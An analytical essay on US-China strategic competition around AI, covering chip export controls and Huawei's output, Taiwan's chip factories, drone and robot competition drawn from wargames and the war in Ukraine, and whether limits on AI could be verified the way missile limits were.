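Export controls have probably both helped and hindered China's chip industry. Controls on chips mean that Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia's have to buy Huawei's, which gives Huawei customers and money. But controls on machinery keep Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, from buying the best lithography machines, so it can't make enough good chips for those customers. Demand for Huawei's chips should therefore exceed supply, and the evidence fits this fairly well.

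Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory is the main constraint. About a third of those chips use high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled from abroad or smuggled, and half use a slower kind. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay near 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's best current chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the four-year-old H100. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* reports that SMIC's most advanced stable production line was running at more than 93 per cent of capacity, and that the AI company Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers to save compute for existing ones.

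The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that US export controls on AI chips should stay. It calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce until 2028 or 2029. On the other side, *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, describes Chinese developers turning to domestic chips, first to run popular models and then to train them. It acknowledges that China's chip programme began years before the AI boom, so the controls cannot have caused all of this shift.

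DeepSeek has provided the best evidence so far that China's chip industry is maturing. At the start of December 2026 it released the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which already handle large-scale user traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* reports that the 950DT has only 17 per cent of the peak arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GB200 but earns nearly 40 per cent as much per hour, because generating text depends more on memory and connections between chips than on arithmetic. The gap remains much wider in training new models, which depends mainly on arithmetic.

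That distinction is less reassuring for American planners than it sounds. Automated researchers and military planning systems are models that need chips to run, so cheap Chinese chips that ran them well would add to China's power even if China trained its models elsewhere or copied them.

Up to the end of 2026, the controls have slowed China more than they have helped it. That balance could change after 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028, although Huawei's chips would still be three to four years behind at the end of the decade. If China built a complete chip industry under pressure, it would no longer have much to fear from American export controls.

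### Selling and denying

In a statement from BIS (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of the controls, defended H200 sales on the commercial grounds that they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Sales can also be defended on grounds of stability, because a China with access to good chips has less reason to fear an American monopoly and more to lose by attacking its supplier. But sales would also make the race closer, which could push developers on both sides to cut corners on safety.

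Sales also reassure the buyer only if it expects them to continue. Washington banned the H20 and then allowed it, and Nvidia stopped shipping the H200 after less than a year. A sensible Chinese planner would therefore buy the chips on offer and keep building factories. John Moolenaar, who chairs a House committee on China, has proposed a rule that would avoid some of this instability. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* describes his plan to let China buy chips just slightly better than those it can mass-produce. The limit would rise predictably as Chinese factories improved, but China would never catch up by buying chips.

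Supporters of denial also argue that it would make AI development safer. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants democracies to keep their AI lead "as large as possible", so that they can afford to slow down and develop the technology carefully. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that fear of China would outlast almost any measured advantage. If she is right, denial would keep alarming Beijing without producing the promised slowdown.

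It is also hard to deny chips only to people whom everyone distrusts. *Superintelligence Strategy* aims its chip controls at rogue actors, but its example of a violation is a company in Singapore that illegally reroutes its chips to China. Tracking every chip might one day help inspectors verify an agreement, but until then it would help one side enforce an embargo on the other.

Whether denying a rival chips makes an attack more likely depends largely on which side thinks time is in its favour. In Fearon's account, the dangerous state is one that expects to decline. Chinese leaders who believe their factories will close the gap in the 2030s have good reason to wait. If they came to believe that the gap was widening and would soon decide who reached superintelligence, they would see chip controls as part of a bid for monopoly and find sabotage more attractive.

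For now there are signs of the first attitude. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers and companies were mostly running different AI races, in efficiency, adoption and physical machines. He attributed this partly to the shortage of compute and partly to Beijing's own priorities. The controls may therefore have helped steer China away from the most dangerous contest, though it could change course once it had the chips.

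### Taiwan

Taiwan governs itself, but Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. Some people think its chip factories protect it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". A war would probably destroy the factories or cut them off from their suppliers, and both powers would suffer. Capturing them intact might not help China for long, because chip-making needs constant adjustment and maintenance, as Liu points out, and TSMC relies heavily on American equipment. The United States has an extra reason to defend an island that makes the chips its AI companies need.

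This shield's restraint on China is weakening. By cutting China off from Taiwan's best factories, the United States has reduced what China would lose if they stopped working. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, still used main processors made by TSMC, according to a teardown cited by Epoch AI. Horinger, one of China's most important AI sites, contains about 105,000 of these chips, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, so it probably runs largely on Taiwanese silicon. But Huawei's newer chips depend much more on SMIC, and Epoch AI expects the foreign stockpile to run out in 2026.

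Hendrycks and his co-authors think the dependence is dangerous. They argue that an invasion would hurt Western AI much more than Chinese AI and could hand China a decisive advantage. They are right about the direction of the effect, but current figures suggest it would be slow. American data centres would keep running on the chips they already had. At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need 26 years to produce as much compute as Nvidia is producing in 2026. The delay would be much shorter than that because Huawei's output will grow and old chips will lose value, but China would still spend years catching up while paying for a major war.

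An attack on the factories makes more sense as a way to stop an American project that needs chips made in the next few years. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists tampering with chip factories among the covert ways to sabotage a bid for monopoly. The deterrence it recommends could make Taiwan a target because of an American company's project in Texas or Tennessee.

Taiwan's chip factories probably neither prevent a war nor cause one. Beijing claimed Taiwan decades before AI chips existed and would still claim it if every factory on the island were destroyed. Losing the factories would make a war more damaging, but governments have often accepted enormous damage in fights over territory.

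If both powers could make all the chips they needed, a war over Taiwan would affect their AI industries less. Neither would gain by destroying the island's chip factories, and an American president facing a blockade would have more time to decide how to respond. But Taiwan could easily be worse off, because both governments would lose an economic reason to keep the peace, and Beijing might doubt that the United States would fight for an island it needed less.

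It would also matter which country became self-sufficient first. If China did, it could withstand a long interruption in chip supply that crippled American AI. If the United States did, China might conclude that American support for Taiwan was about to weaken and decide to wait. Epoch AI projects that China will not make competitive chips in large numbers before 2030, which would give the United States a few years to build factories at home before China could become self-sufficient.

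## Are drones and robots safer to compete over?

Factory robots are fairly safe for rivals to compete over, at least while people still have to build and run the factories. Only some kinds of drones are safe to compete over, because drones range from hand-sized scouts to underwater craft that might one day follow missile submarines. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that the United States compete in drones, but it also lists next-generation drones among the weapons that might give one state a decisive advantage.

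The Cold War suggests four questions to ask about competition in any field, including drones and robots: can it threaten a second-strike force, does it reward the side that moves first, does it leave leaders less time to decide, and can a rival see it growing? Missiles with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) threatened second-strike forces and rewarded moving first, but SALT I permitted them.

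### Losing a machine instead of a crew

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested whether the absence of a crew explains such differences in response.

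He recruited 28 people with military experience, divided them at random into seven teams and gave each team half an hour to plan an American response to a crisis. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally, and the wreckage had fallen on Katunian soil. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed plane and that all four people on board had died.

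All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, but none of the teams that lost a drone did. The drone teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights or a show of force near the border. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one player said. Two of the teams that lost a crew also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. Only one drone team planned to send forces in to recover the wreckage, and only if it was easy.

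Seven teams is a very small sample, but the split is unlikely to be due to luck. If three of the seven would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, the chance that they would be exactly the three teams with dead crews was 1 in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

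The drone teams still worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia did it again. He accepts that a country could stop holding back as its losses mount, and sooner if it has few drones. His players were all from the American military, so the results are weaker evidence of how Chinese officers or elected leaders would behave.

Drones may cause more incidents because a government risks less by sending them. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players could also be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) concludes that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. He writes that they "create new rungs on the escalation ladder" (quoted in MIT Security Studies Program, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). A government can use drones instead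 of taking a bigger step, or to act when it otherwise would not have.

Whether drones make war less likely overall depends on how many incidents they cause and how likely each incident is to lead to war, compared with crewed aircraft. Nobody knows either number. If a drone incident is a quarter as likely to lead to war as one with a crewed aircraft, drones lower the total risk only if they cause fewer than four times as many incidents.

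### When machines make the decisions

A Predator has a human pilot on the ground, and Lin-Greenberg's teams had time to talk. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) looks at a harder case, centred on a wargame set in a future East Asia. The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance a China that dominated the region, and all four countries had AI and autonomous weapons.

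The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institute, published an account of the moves. After an American cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier and a large US–Japanese naval exercise, China's AI sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in this, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies sent uncrewed aircraft to hunt the submarines, China shot them down.

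The United States and Japan then lost patience and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China replied with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered casualties and withdrew. The game ended there, but the American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another while nobody cared. The first human deaths made it "a different game". This agrees with Lin-Greenberg's finding that leaders react far more strongly to deaths than to broken machines. But in the RAND game, attacks on machines also led to those deaths. China could treat an empty cargo ship and a few pilotless aircraft as minor targets, while the allies saw a campaign they had to stop.

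According to RAND, escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and machines did the fighting, which was roughly how the allies had organised their forces. It was most likely when machines made the decisions and people were in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' more cautious arrangement also left them reacting to China's moves, so a government that wanted to win could decide to hand more decisions to machines even if it understood the danger.

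The study also suggested that crewed forces may be better at deterring an attack. If a government will not fight over a lost drone, a rival has less to fear from shooting one down. Replacing American patrol crews near Taiwan with drones would probably make an accidental clash less dangerous, but it might also make China less afraid to start a clash deliberately.

This was one game with no comparison group, so it is evidence that such a chain of events is possible, but not that it is likely. Newer exercises have the same limitation. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (2026), the journalist Joshua Keating describes playing a Chinese general in a wargame at Stanford's Hoover Institution. The Chinese players were taking a cautious approach to Taiwan when an AI-enabled system malfunctioned, fired on an American vessel and killed some of the soldiers on board. The two countries were soon close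 to war. The accident was scripted, so it reflects what planners worry about and does not show how often such accidents would happen.

Breaking Defense (2024) reported on an earlier exercise by the Hoover Institution and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules to prevent collisions involving uncrewed craft, even if China refused to adopt them or agreed and then broke them. A drone that predictably keeps its distance is less likely to start a fight, whatever the other side's drones do.

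The war in Ukraine is pushing armies towards more autonomous weapons. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, but they depend on a continuous link to a human operator. An enemy can jam that link, and an autonomous drone can keep going without it. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, probably in mid-2024, without human oversight. If the report is correct, this was the first publicly known case of drones doing so in combat.

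Jamming gives each side a military reason to make its drones autonomous, even if it does not fear what its rival is building. The encouraging results from Lin-Greenberg's experiments will therefore apply to a shrinking share of drones. Those results are also about how people react to losing a drone, but an autonomous drone can start a crisis by killing someone no officer decided to kill.

### The strike on Russia's bombers

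In June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear force with small drones that Ukrainian agents had spent months smuggling deep into Russia. More than 100 drones struck five air bases and destroyed 20 to 40 warplanes, according to Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases*. But American officials estimated at the time that about 20 aircraft had been hit and 10 destroyed, Reuters reported. The targets included long-range bombers that Russia was using to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine but could also arm with nuclear ones.

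The raid did not come close to disarming Russia, which keeps most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and submarines. Bombers parked in the open at known airfields are among the easiest nuclear targets. A small drone carries far too little explosive to break open a missile silo, and it cannot follow a submarine. It could probably damage a mobile missile launcher, but only if the attacker found the launcher and had drones waiting nearby.

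Russia's published nuclear policy allows it to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks sites on which its nuclear retaliation depends, but Russia answered the raid with conventional missiles and drones. One likely reason is that it still had thousands of warheads and did not have to use them right away, as the theory of second-strike forces predicts. A country with a smaller arsenal, or one that suspected a larger attack was about to follow, might be less willing to wait.

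An attack of this kind favours whoever strikes first, because it works best before a war begins, while the aircraft are still in the open and nobody is checking lorries. Satellites can detect very little of the preparation. The United States has reason to worry too, since it normally keeps all its B-2 stealth bombers at one base in Missouri. In March 2025, three months before the Ukrainian raid, the American government held a wargame on defending its domestic bases against drones.

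Fortunately, the remedy is fairly cheap and threatens nobody. Hangars, nets, jammers and dispersal would all make bombers harder to destroy.

More advanced drones could pose a much bigger threat. Underwater drones that could find and trail missile submarines would endanger the most survivable part of a nuclear force. Even drones built to hunt ordinary submarines could cause alarm, because a government that lost contact with one of its submarines might not know which kind they were hunting. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* raises the related worry that autonomous weapons with AI-made targeting plans could attack sites connected with nuclear weapons.

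Better searching does not guarantee success, though, because the defender can also use AI. A RAND report summarised in ScienceBlog's *the next war will be won* predicts "fog of war machines", AI systems that would direct swarms of decoys to mislead an enemy's sensors. This supports Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike. A submarine commander with a dozen convincing decoys might be safer than one who has none but faces a weaker hunter. But the balance between hiding and finding could shift several times, and each shift might frighten the side that was behind.

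### Who is building what

By 2026 drones had become a major American military priority. Siegel's *Pentagon Revvs Up Drone Attack Mission* reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced $56 billion for them in the 2027 budget. The Pentagon says it invested more than $6 billion in them over the previous year, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM*.

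Production is still modest. The main effort to buy small attack drones is the Drone Dominance Program, which holds competitions and places orders with the winners. *The US Military's $1 Billion Drone Plan to Take on China* (Brest, 2026) gives the size of the first two orders and the plan for the whole programme.

| | Drones | Cost | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First order | 30,000 | $150 million | $5,000 |
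| Second order | 60,000 | $300 million | $5,000 |
| Whole programme, as planned | about 300,000 | $1.1 billion | about $3,700 |

The average price did not fall between the two orders, although the Pentagon wants to cut it to about $3,000, according to dpa-AFX's *War Department Buys 30000 Drones, Ordering 60,000 More*. Ukraine pays $500 to $1,000 for its drones and makes about 500,000 small attack drones a month. Reuters' *Pentagon says US industry still years from matching Ukraine’s wartime output* (2026) reports that the American programme will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. That is about 12 days of Ukrainian production.

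China's armed forces publish no comparable orders, but its civilian industry suggests what they could buy. Siegel puts China's share of the global drone market at almost 90 per cent. Ukraine still relies partly on Chinese components for its enormous drone output, so China could presumably equip its own forces on at least that scale. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026) also describes China as far ahead in batteries, which determine how far a small drone can fly and how much it can carry. The institute treats Chinese civilian research, such as work on lighter lithium-sulphur batteries, as a guide to future military drones.

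The United States is trying to remove China from its drone supply chain. The second Drone Dominance order was the first to exclude Chinese brushless motors and battery packs, and in July 2026 the Pentagon tightened its rules on American-made parts. These restrictions make drones harder to build in the short run. They are a sensible precaution, since China could cut off the parts in a war, but they would also deprive China of one way to restrain the United States without fighting.

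Competition over drones shows signs of a security dilemma. Travis Metz, who runs the programme, told Brest that he wanted the United States to have enough lethal drones that it would never have to use them. He was thinking of a possible war with China, in which long-range drones would matter most. A Chinese planner who reads the interview will see a country preparing to fight in the Pacific, even if the United States hopes to avoid a war.

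At least one Chinese observer has drawn a calmer conclusion. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Scholar Says Pentagon Talks With Automakers Expose Structural Strain* (2026) describes a commentary by Zhang Guoxi of Sichuan International Studies University on reports that the Pentagon had asked General Motors and Ford about mass-producing drones. Zhang took the talks as a sign that decades of moving factories abroad had weakened American industry. That reading is less likely to cause panic, but it could make a Chinese leader too confident.

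American plans may also move more slowly than the speeches suggest. In September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer (Military Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The target date is October 2027, and Congress has not yet approved it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress*. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks to the rapid AI transformation the Pentagon wants.

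Much of the equipment is defensive. In 2026 the Pentagon delivered more than 24,000 counter-drone systems and about 1,300 attack drones to its forces in the Middle East. Counter-drone systems do not threaten another country's territory, but they can protect an army while it attacks, as Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles did in 1973.

It is hard to say how much warning a drone build-up would give. RAND's researchers think armies could store cheap robots for years and test them occasionally, much as they do missiles, but Metz thinks stored drones would soon be out of date. If he is right, a large new stockpile would be most useful in its first months, and a government that had just built one would have some reason to fight soon. A rival would then care most about how many drones the country could make in a month, which is harder to work out than the number of planes parked at its air bases.

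Nobody is likely to keep a monopoly on cheap drones for long. When the United States first used one-way attack drones in combat, against Iran, it used a model copied from Iran's own Shahed-136. Because good designs spread quickly, a lead in drones is much less frightening than a lead in superintelligence might be.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether all this makes a great-power war more likely. The answer depends on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence, whether the two countries are racing or just modernising, and whether a race would end in war or in stable deterrence. For drones, the first question is probably the most important. In Ukraine, they have made it very dangerous for soldiers to move in the open, which helps defenders. But the raid on the bomber bases showed that they can also help an attacker who has surprise.

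### Robots in factories

Competition over robots looks much milder. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 542,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024. China installed 295,000 of them, more than eight times as many as the United States, which installed 34,200. Most of these robots are mechanical arms that weld, lift or assemble things in one place.

Humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people and could in principle work anywhere people do, are still rare. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 worldwide in 2025. Chinese firms such as AgiBot and Unitree made most of them, while American developers such as Tesla and Figure shipped only a few hundred.

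Industrial robots such as welding arms can make their owners richer but can't find submarines, and other countries get some of the economic benefit through cheaper goods. Installing robots takes years of planning and investment, and companies publish sales figures in the meantime. China has bought more than half of the world's new industrial robots every year since 2021, and neither the Chinese nor the US government has treated this as a reason to threaten force. Nearly any military lead of that size would have caused more alarm.

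A country that falls steadily behind in manufacturing may eventually become the declining power in Fearon's account, but that would take decades, as with Soviet living standards in the Cold War. As long as robots only help people do factory work, governments have plenty of time to respond.

### If robots could build the factories

The case against this optimism depends on what happens when robots no longer need people. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that AI would first automate research and office work, then use its new abilities to solve the remaining problems in robotics, which he considered mainly software problems. AI would at first direct human workers in factories, and eventually robots would run the factories alone. Robots could then build more robots and factories, which he expected to give the leading economy explosive growth and a huge arsenal.

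Competition over robots that can build more robots rewards an early start much more than competition over ordinary factories does, because growth is compound rather than steady. Suppose a country's robots can build enough new robots and factories to double their number every year. After five years, the country has 32 times as many as it started with. A rival that starts from the same point one year later will always have half as many, and one that starts two years later will have a quarter. The absolute gap also doubles every year.

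But the country that leads in AI would not necessarily win. If its rival began with eight times as many robots and both countries doubled their numbers every year, the AI leader would need a three-year head start to draw level, because eight is three doublings. China's lead in industrial robots could therefore be very valuable in the kind of race that Aschenbrenner expected the leader in AI to win. So China might worry about American AI while the United States worries about Chinese factories.

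Automated factories could also switch to weapons more quickly. Ford started building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 but did not reach its peak rate of about one bomber an hour until 1944, because it had to design special tools, build the plant and train tens of thousands of workers. General-purpose robots would not need the training, and one successful program could be copied to all of them at once. A country might then see a rival's large civilian industry become a large arms industry within months.

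Labour is only one limit on production, however. Drones also need explosives, magnets, batteries and motors, and robots cannot assemble drones without them. The American drone programme has plenty of money and political support but still struggles to replace Chinese components. Metz told Reuters that getting from nothing to 200,000 drones was much harder than expanding further would be. That suggests production grows slowly at first and then faster, so the early years of an industrial build-up may be a poor guide to the later ones.

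Aschenbrenner would answer that superhuman engineers could design around shortages and automate the mines and chemical plants too. They could probably remove some bottlenecks, but each new plant would still take time to build, and the slowest to build would hold back the rest. His faster scenarios, in which output doubles several times a year, require nearly every part of the supply chain to speed up together.

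Even an enormous arsenal of drones would not automatically defeat nuclear deterrence. A billion small drones would be no better than a million at finding a submarine in the open ocean. But the extra drones could make a large difference in a conventional war over Taiwan, where each side would lose thousands of machines. The millions of missile interceptors that Aschenbrenner imagined would be more alarming because they could block a rival's retaliatory strike, the same concern that led the ABM Treaty to limit missile defences. A rival could respond with more missiles and decoys, but only if its factories could keep up.

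### Where the dangers lie

The four questions give different answers for machines that a politician might put in the same speech.

| | Threat to second-strike forces | Reward for moving first | Time to decide | Visibility of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Drones with human operators** | Mainly to bombers in the open | High against unprotected targets | People still choose when to attack | Poor: many small makers and civilian parts |
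| **Autonomous drones** | Could extend to mobile launchers and submarines | High, especially for a surprise attack | Much less when both sides use them | Very poor: a software update can add autonomy |
| **Today's factory robots** | None | Low | No effect | Good: public sales and large buildings |
| **Fully automated factories** | Indirect, mainly through mass missile defence | High, but over months or years | Little effect during a crisis | Factories visible, but their next product is not |

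Drones look worst on visibility. Satellite images can show how many bombers are on a runway, but they cannot show whether a warehouse of quadcopters will be used to inspect crops or attack an air base. The difficulty of telling military machines from civilian ones would be a serious problem for any agreement. Poor visibility also makes the other three answers worse, because a government that cannot see what its rival has must guess, and its generals will usually find it safest to guess high.

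Competing in drones would be safer if governments put most of their effort into counter-drone defences and short-range weapons that people control, and accepted some limits on machines that search for submarines or mobile missiles. Hendrycks's general recommendation does not make this distinction. Commercial pressure will not favour the safer systems either, since better batteries, cameras and navigation software improve both kinds.

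Robotics is different because its worst dangers still depend on a large advance in AI. Today's robots cannot build a factory by themselves, and the country with the most robots has not been able to use that lead to control anyone. If AI systems learned to run entire supply chains, robotics would become part of the contest for strategic monopoly that Hendrycks wants rivals to avoid. Many of the advances towards that point would come from companies trying to make cheaper cars and washing machines.

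## Could limits on AI be verified as missile limits were?

Rivals could probably verify limits on the largest AI data centres and training runs, although many of the tools are unfinished. They cannot yet verify limits on what an AI system can do or what its owner uses it for. *Verification* means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement. Limits on missile silos were fairly easy to verify because silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use. Even so, the superpowers did not let each other's missile inspectors in until the late 1980s.

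### How the superpowers checked each other

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so Washington wanted to inspect suspicious sites. Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach AI negotiators, that neither came from a technical expert. The Limited Test Ban Treaty did not ban underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors.

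A proposed freeze on missiles failed the following year, partly for a similar reason. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused.

Under SALT I, each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them. The negotiators limited launchers partly because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile's nose cone.

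Better satellites help explain why SALT succeeded where the freeze had failed. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) puts more weight on changes in the rockets and their launch sites. By the early 1970s, Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos at remote sites, while space rockets had grown larger and still used open launch pads. Telling the two apart had been a serious problem for American intelligence analysts in 1962, but it was now easy. If this explanation is right, governments can sometimes make limits on a technology easier to verify by building and deploying its military version differently from its civilian one.

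Inspectors finally gained entry under the INF Treaty of 1987. They watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited bases at short notice and monitored the gates of a missile factory. One problem was that the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from outside as the legal SS-25. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes the solution, a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

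The United States was wary of inspection too. It had demanded the right to inspect any site at any time. When the Soviet Union began to accept the idea in 1987, the United States narrowed its proposal because Soviet inspectors could have asked to enter sensitive American sites. The treaty's inspections ended after 13 years. START I later let inspectors count the warheads on a missile, while covers hid the warheads' design.

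Gorbachev's arrival probably made such openness easier. According to New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible.

Satellites were good at detecting large violations. In 1983 they revealed a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

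The methods used to verify missile limits were much less useful against biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned their development, production and stockpiling but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but Western governments learned its true scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989.

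### Proof and secrecy

Governments often refuse inspections even when an agreement would save both sides a lot of money. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who learns enough to be sure that a military base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. This was one of the problems with the Baruch Plan. An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would do better to attack using what it has learned.

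A simplified version of their model shows when both conditions can hold. Suppose a state would gain 10 by cheating undetected and lose 30 if inspectors caught it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 25 per cent, because 0.75 × 10 equals 0.25 × 30. Suppose also that the inspecting state gains military information worth 4 for every 10 percentage points in the chance of detection, and that without that information an attack would leave it 12 worse off than keeping the agreement. Above 30 per cent, the information is worth more than 12, so the inspecting state would do better to attack. The two states can therefore agree on any level of inspection that gives a chance of detection between 25 and 30 per cent.

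| | Gain from undetected cheating | Value of information per 10 points of detection | Detection needed | Detection the inspected state can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Modest prize** | 10 | 4 | 25% | 30% | Yes |
| **Large prize** | 90 | 4 | 75% | 30% | No |
| **Large prize, inspections that reveal less** | 90 | 1.5 | 75% | 80% | Yes |

In the second row, the gain from cheating is so large that only very intrusive inspection would deter it, and the inspected state cannot safely allow that. In the third row, the gain is just as large, but inspections reveal fewer secrets. Coe and Vaynman also show that if inspection gave the inspector no military advantage, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is the best theoretical reason to work on inspection methods that protect secrets.

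Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is an extreme example of the trade-off. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it expected the United States to use the results to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain also resisted the inspections that a broad arms agreement would have needed, because they might have exposed its weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count.

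A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to verify than a complete ban, because a few hidden weapons matter much less to a rival that already faces a hundred. A limit on total compute is like the limit of a hundred weapons, while a ban on superintelligence is more like the complete ban, since one successful violation might decide the contest.

A secretive government also has more to lose from inspection, because less about it is already public. Chinese leaders might therefore fear inspectors more than American leaders would, although American AI companies would have many trade secrets to protect.

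### Why AI may be in a "dead zone"

Vaynman and Volpe trace the trade-off to two features of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors must look. *Integration* is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it, which determines how many unrelated secrets inspectors could discover.

They listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons, from firearms to satellites. Some changed so much over time that they count more than once, which gives 29 cases. They rated each case high or low on both features and compared the ratings with the history of negotiations. The table also includes chips and AI models, which are not among the 29 cases.

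| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions are easy to tell apart** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970 | 16 cases, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| **Military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart** | 6 cases, including nuclear technology and long-range rockets before 1970 | 5 cases, including biotechnology since 1953, cyber weapons and drones since 2006; also chips and AI models |

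The superpowers reached agreements both on weapons that are easy to tell apart from civilian technology and on nuclear technology. For warships and similar weapons, states often relied on spying or let inspectors visit only certain places. Nuclear technology needed much closer inspection because the same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. Governments could accept this because a visit to a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft.

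The paper calls the bottom right-hand group a "dead zone". Its only agreement is the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union violated on an enormous scale. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the list of banned weapons, since a craft that can repair a satellite can also disable one. Verifying a ban would have required inspecting spacecraft, and the Americans feared what that would reveal.

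Five cases are not many, and one of them is motor vehicles, which hardly any government has wanted to limit. The dataset excludes chips because a chip is a component, not a weapon. The appendix still rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely used. According to the appendix, however, counting such technologies would exaggerate the support for the theory, because states had little to gain from limiting them.

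In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe argue that AI models fall firmly in the dead zone. The same model can plan deliveries or a military campaign, and checking which it does could mean showing inspectors its algorithms, training data and how its owner uses it. They therefore reject proposals for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants.

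They instead propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and require them to explain their decisions in terms people can follow. Other countries would have to adopt the same standards to receive advanced military AI. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, much as the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention because staying outside it could have cost up to $600 million a year.

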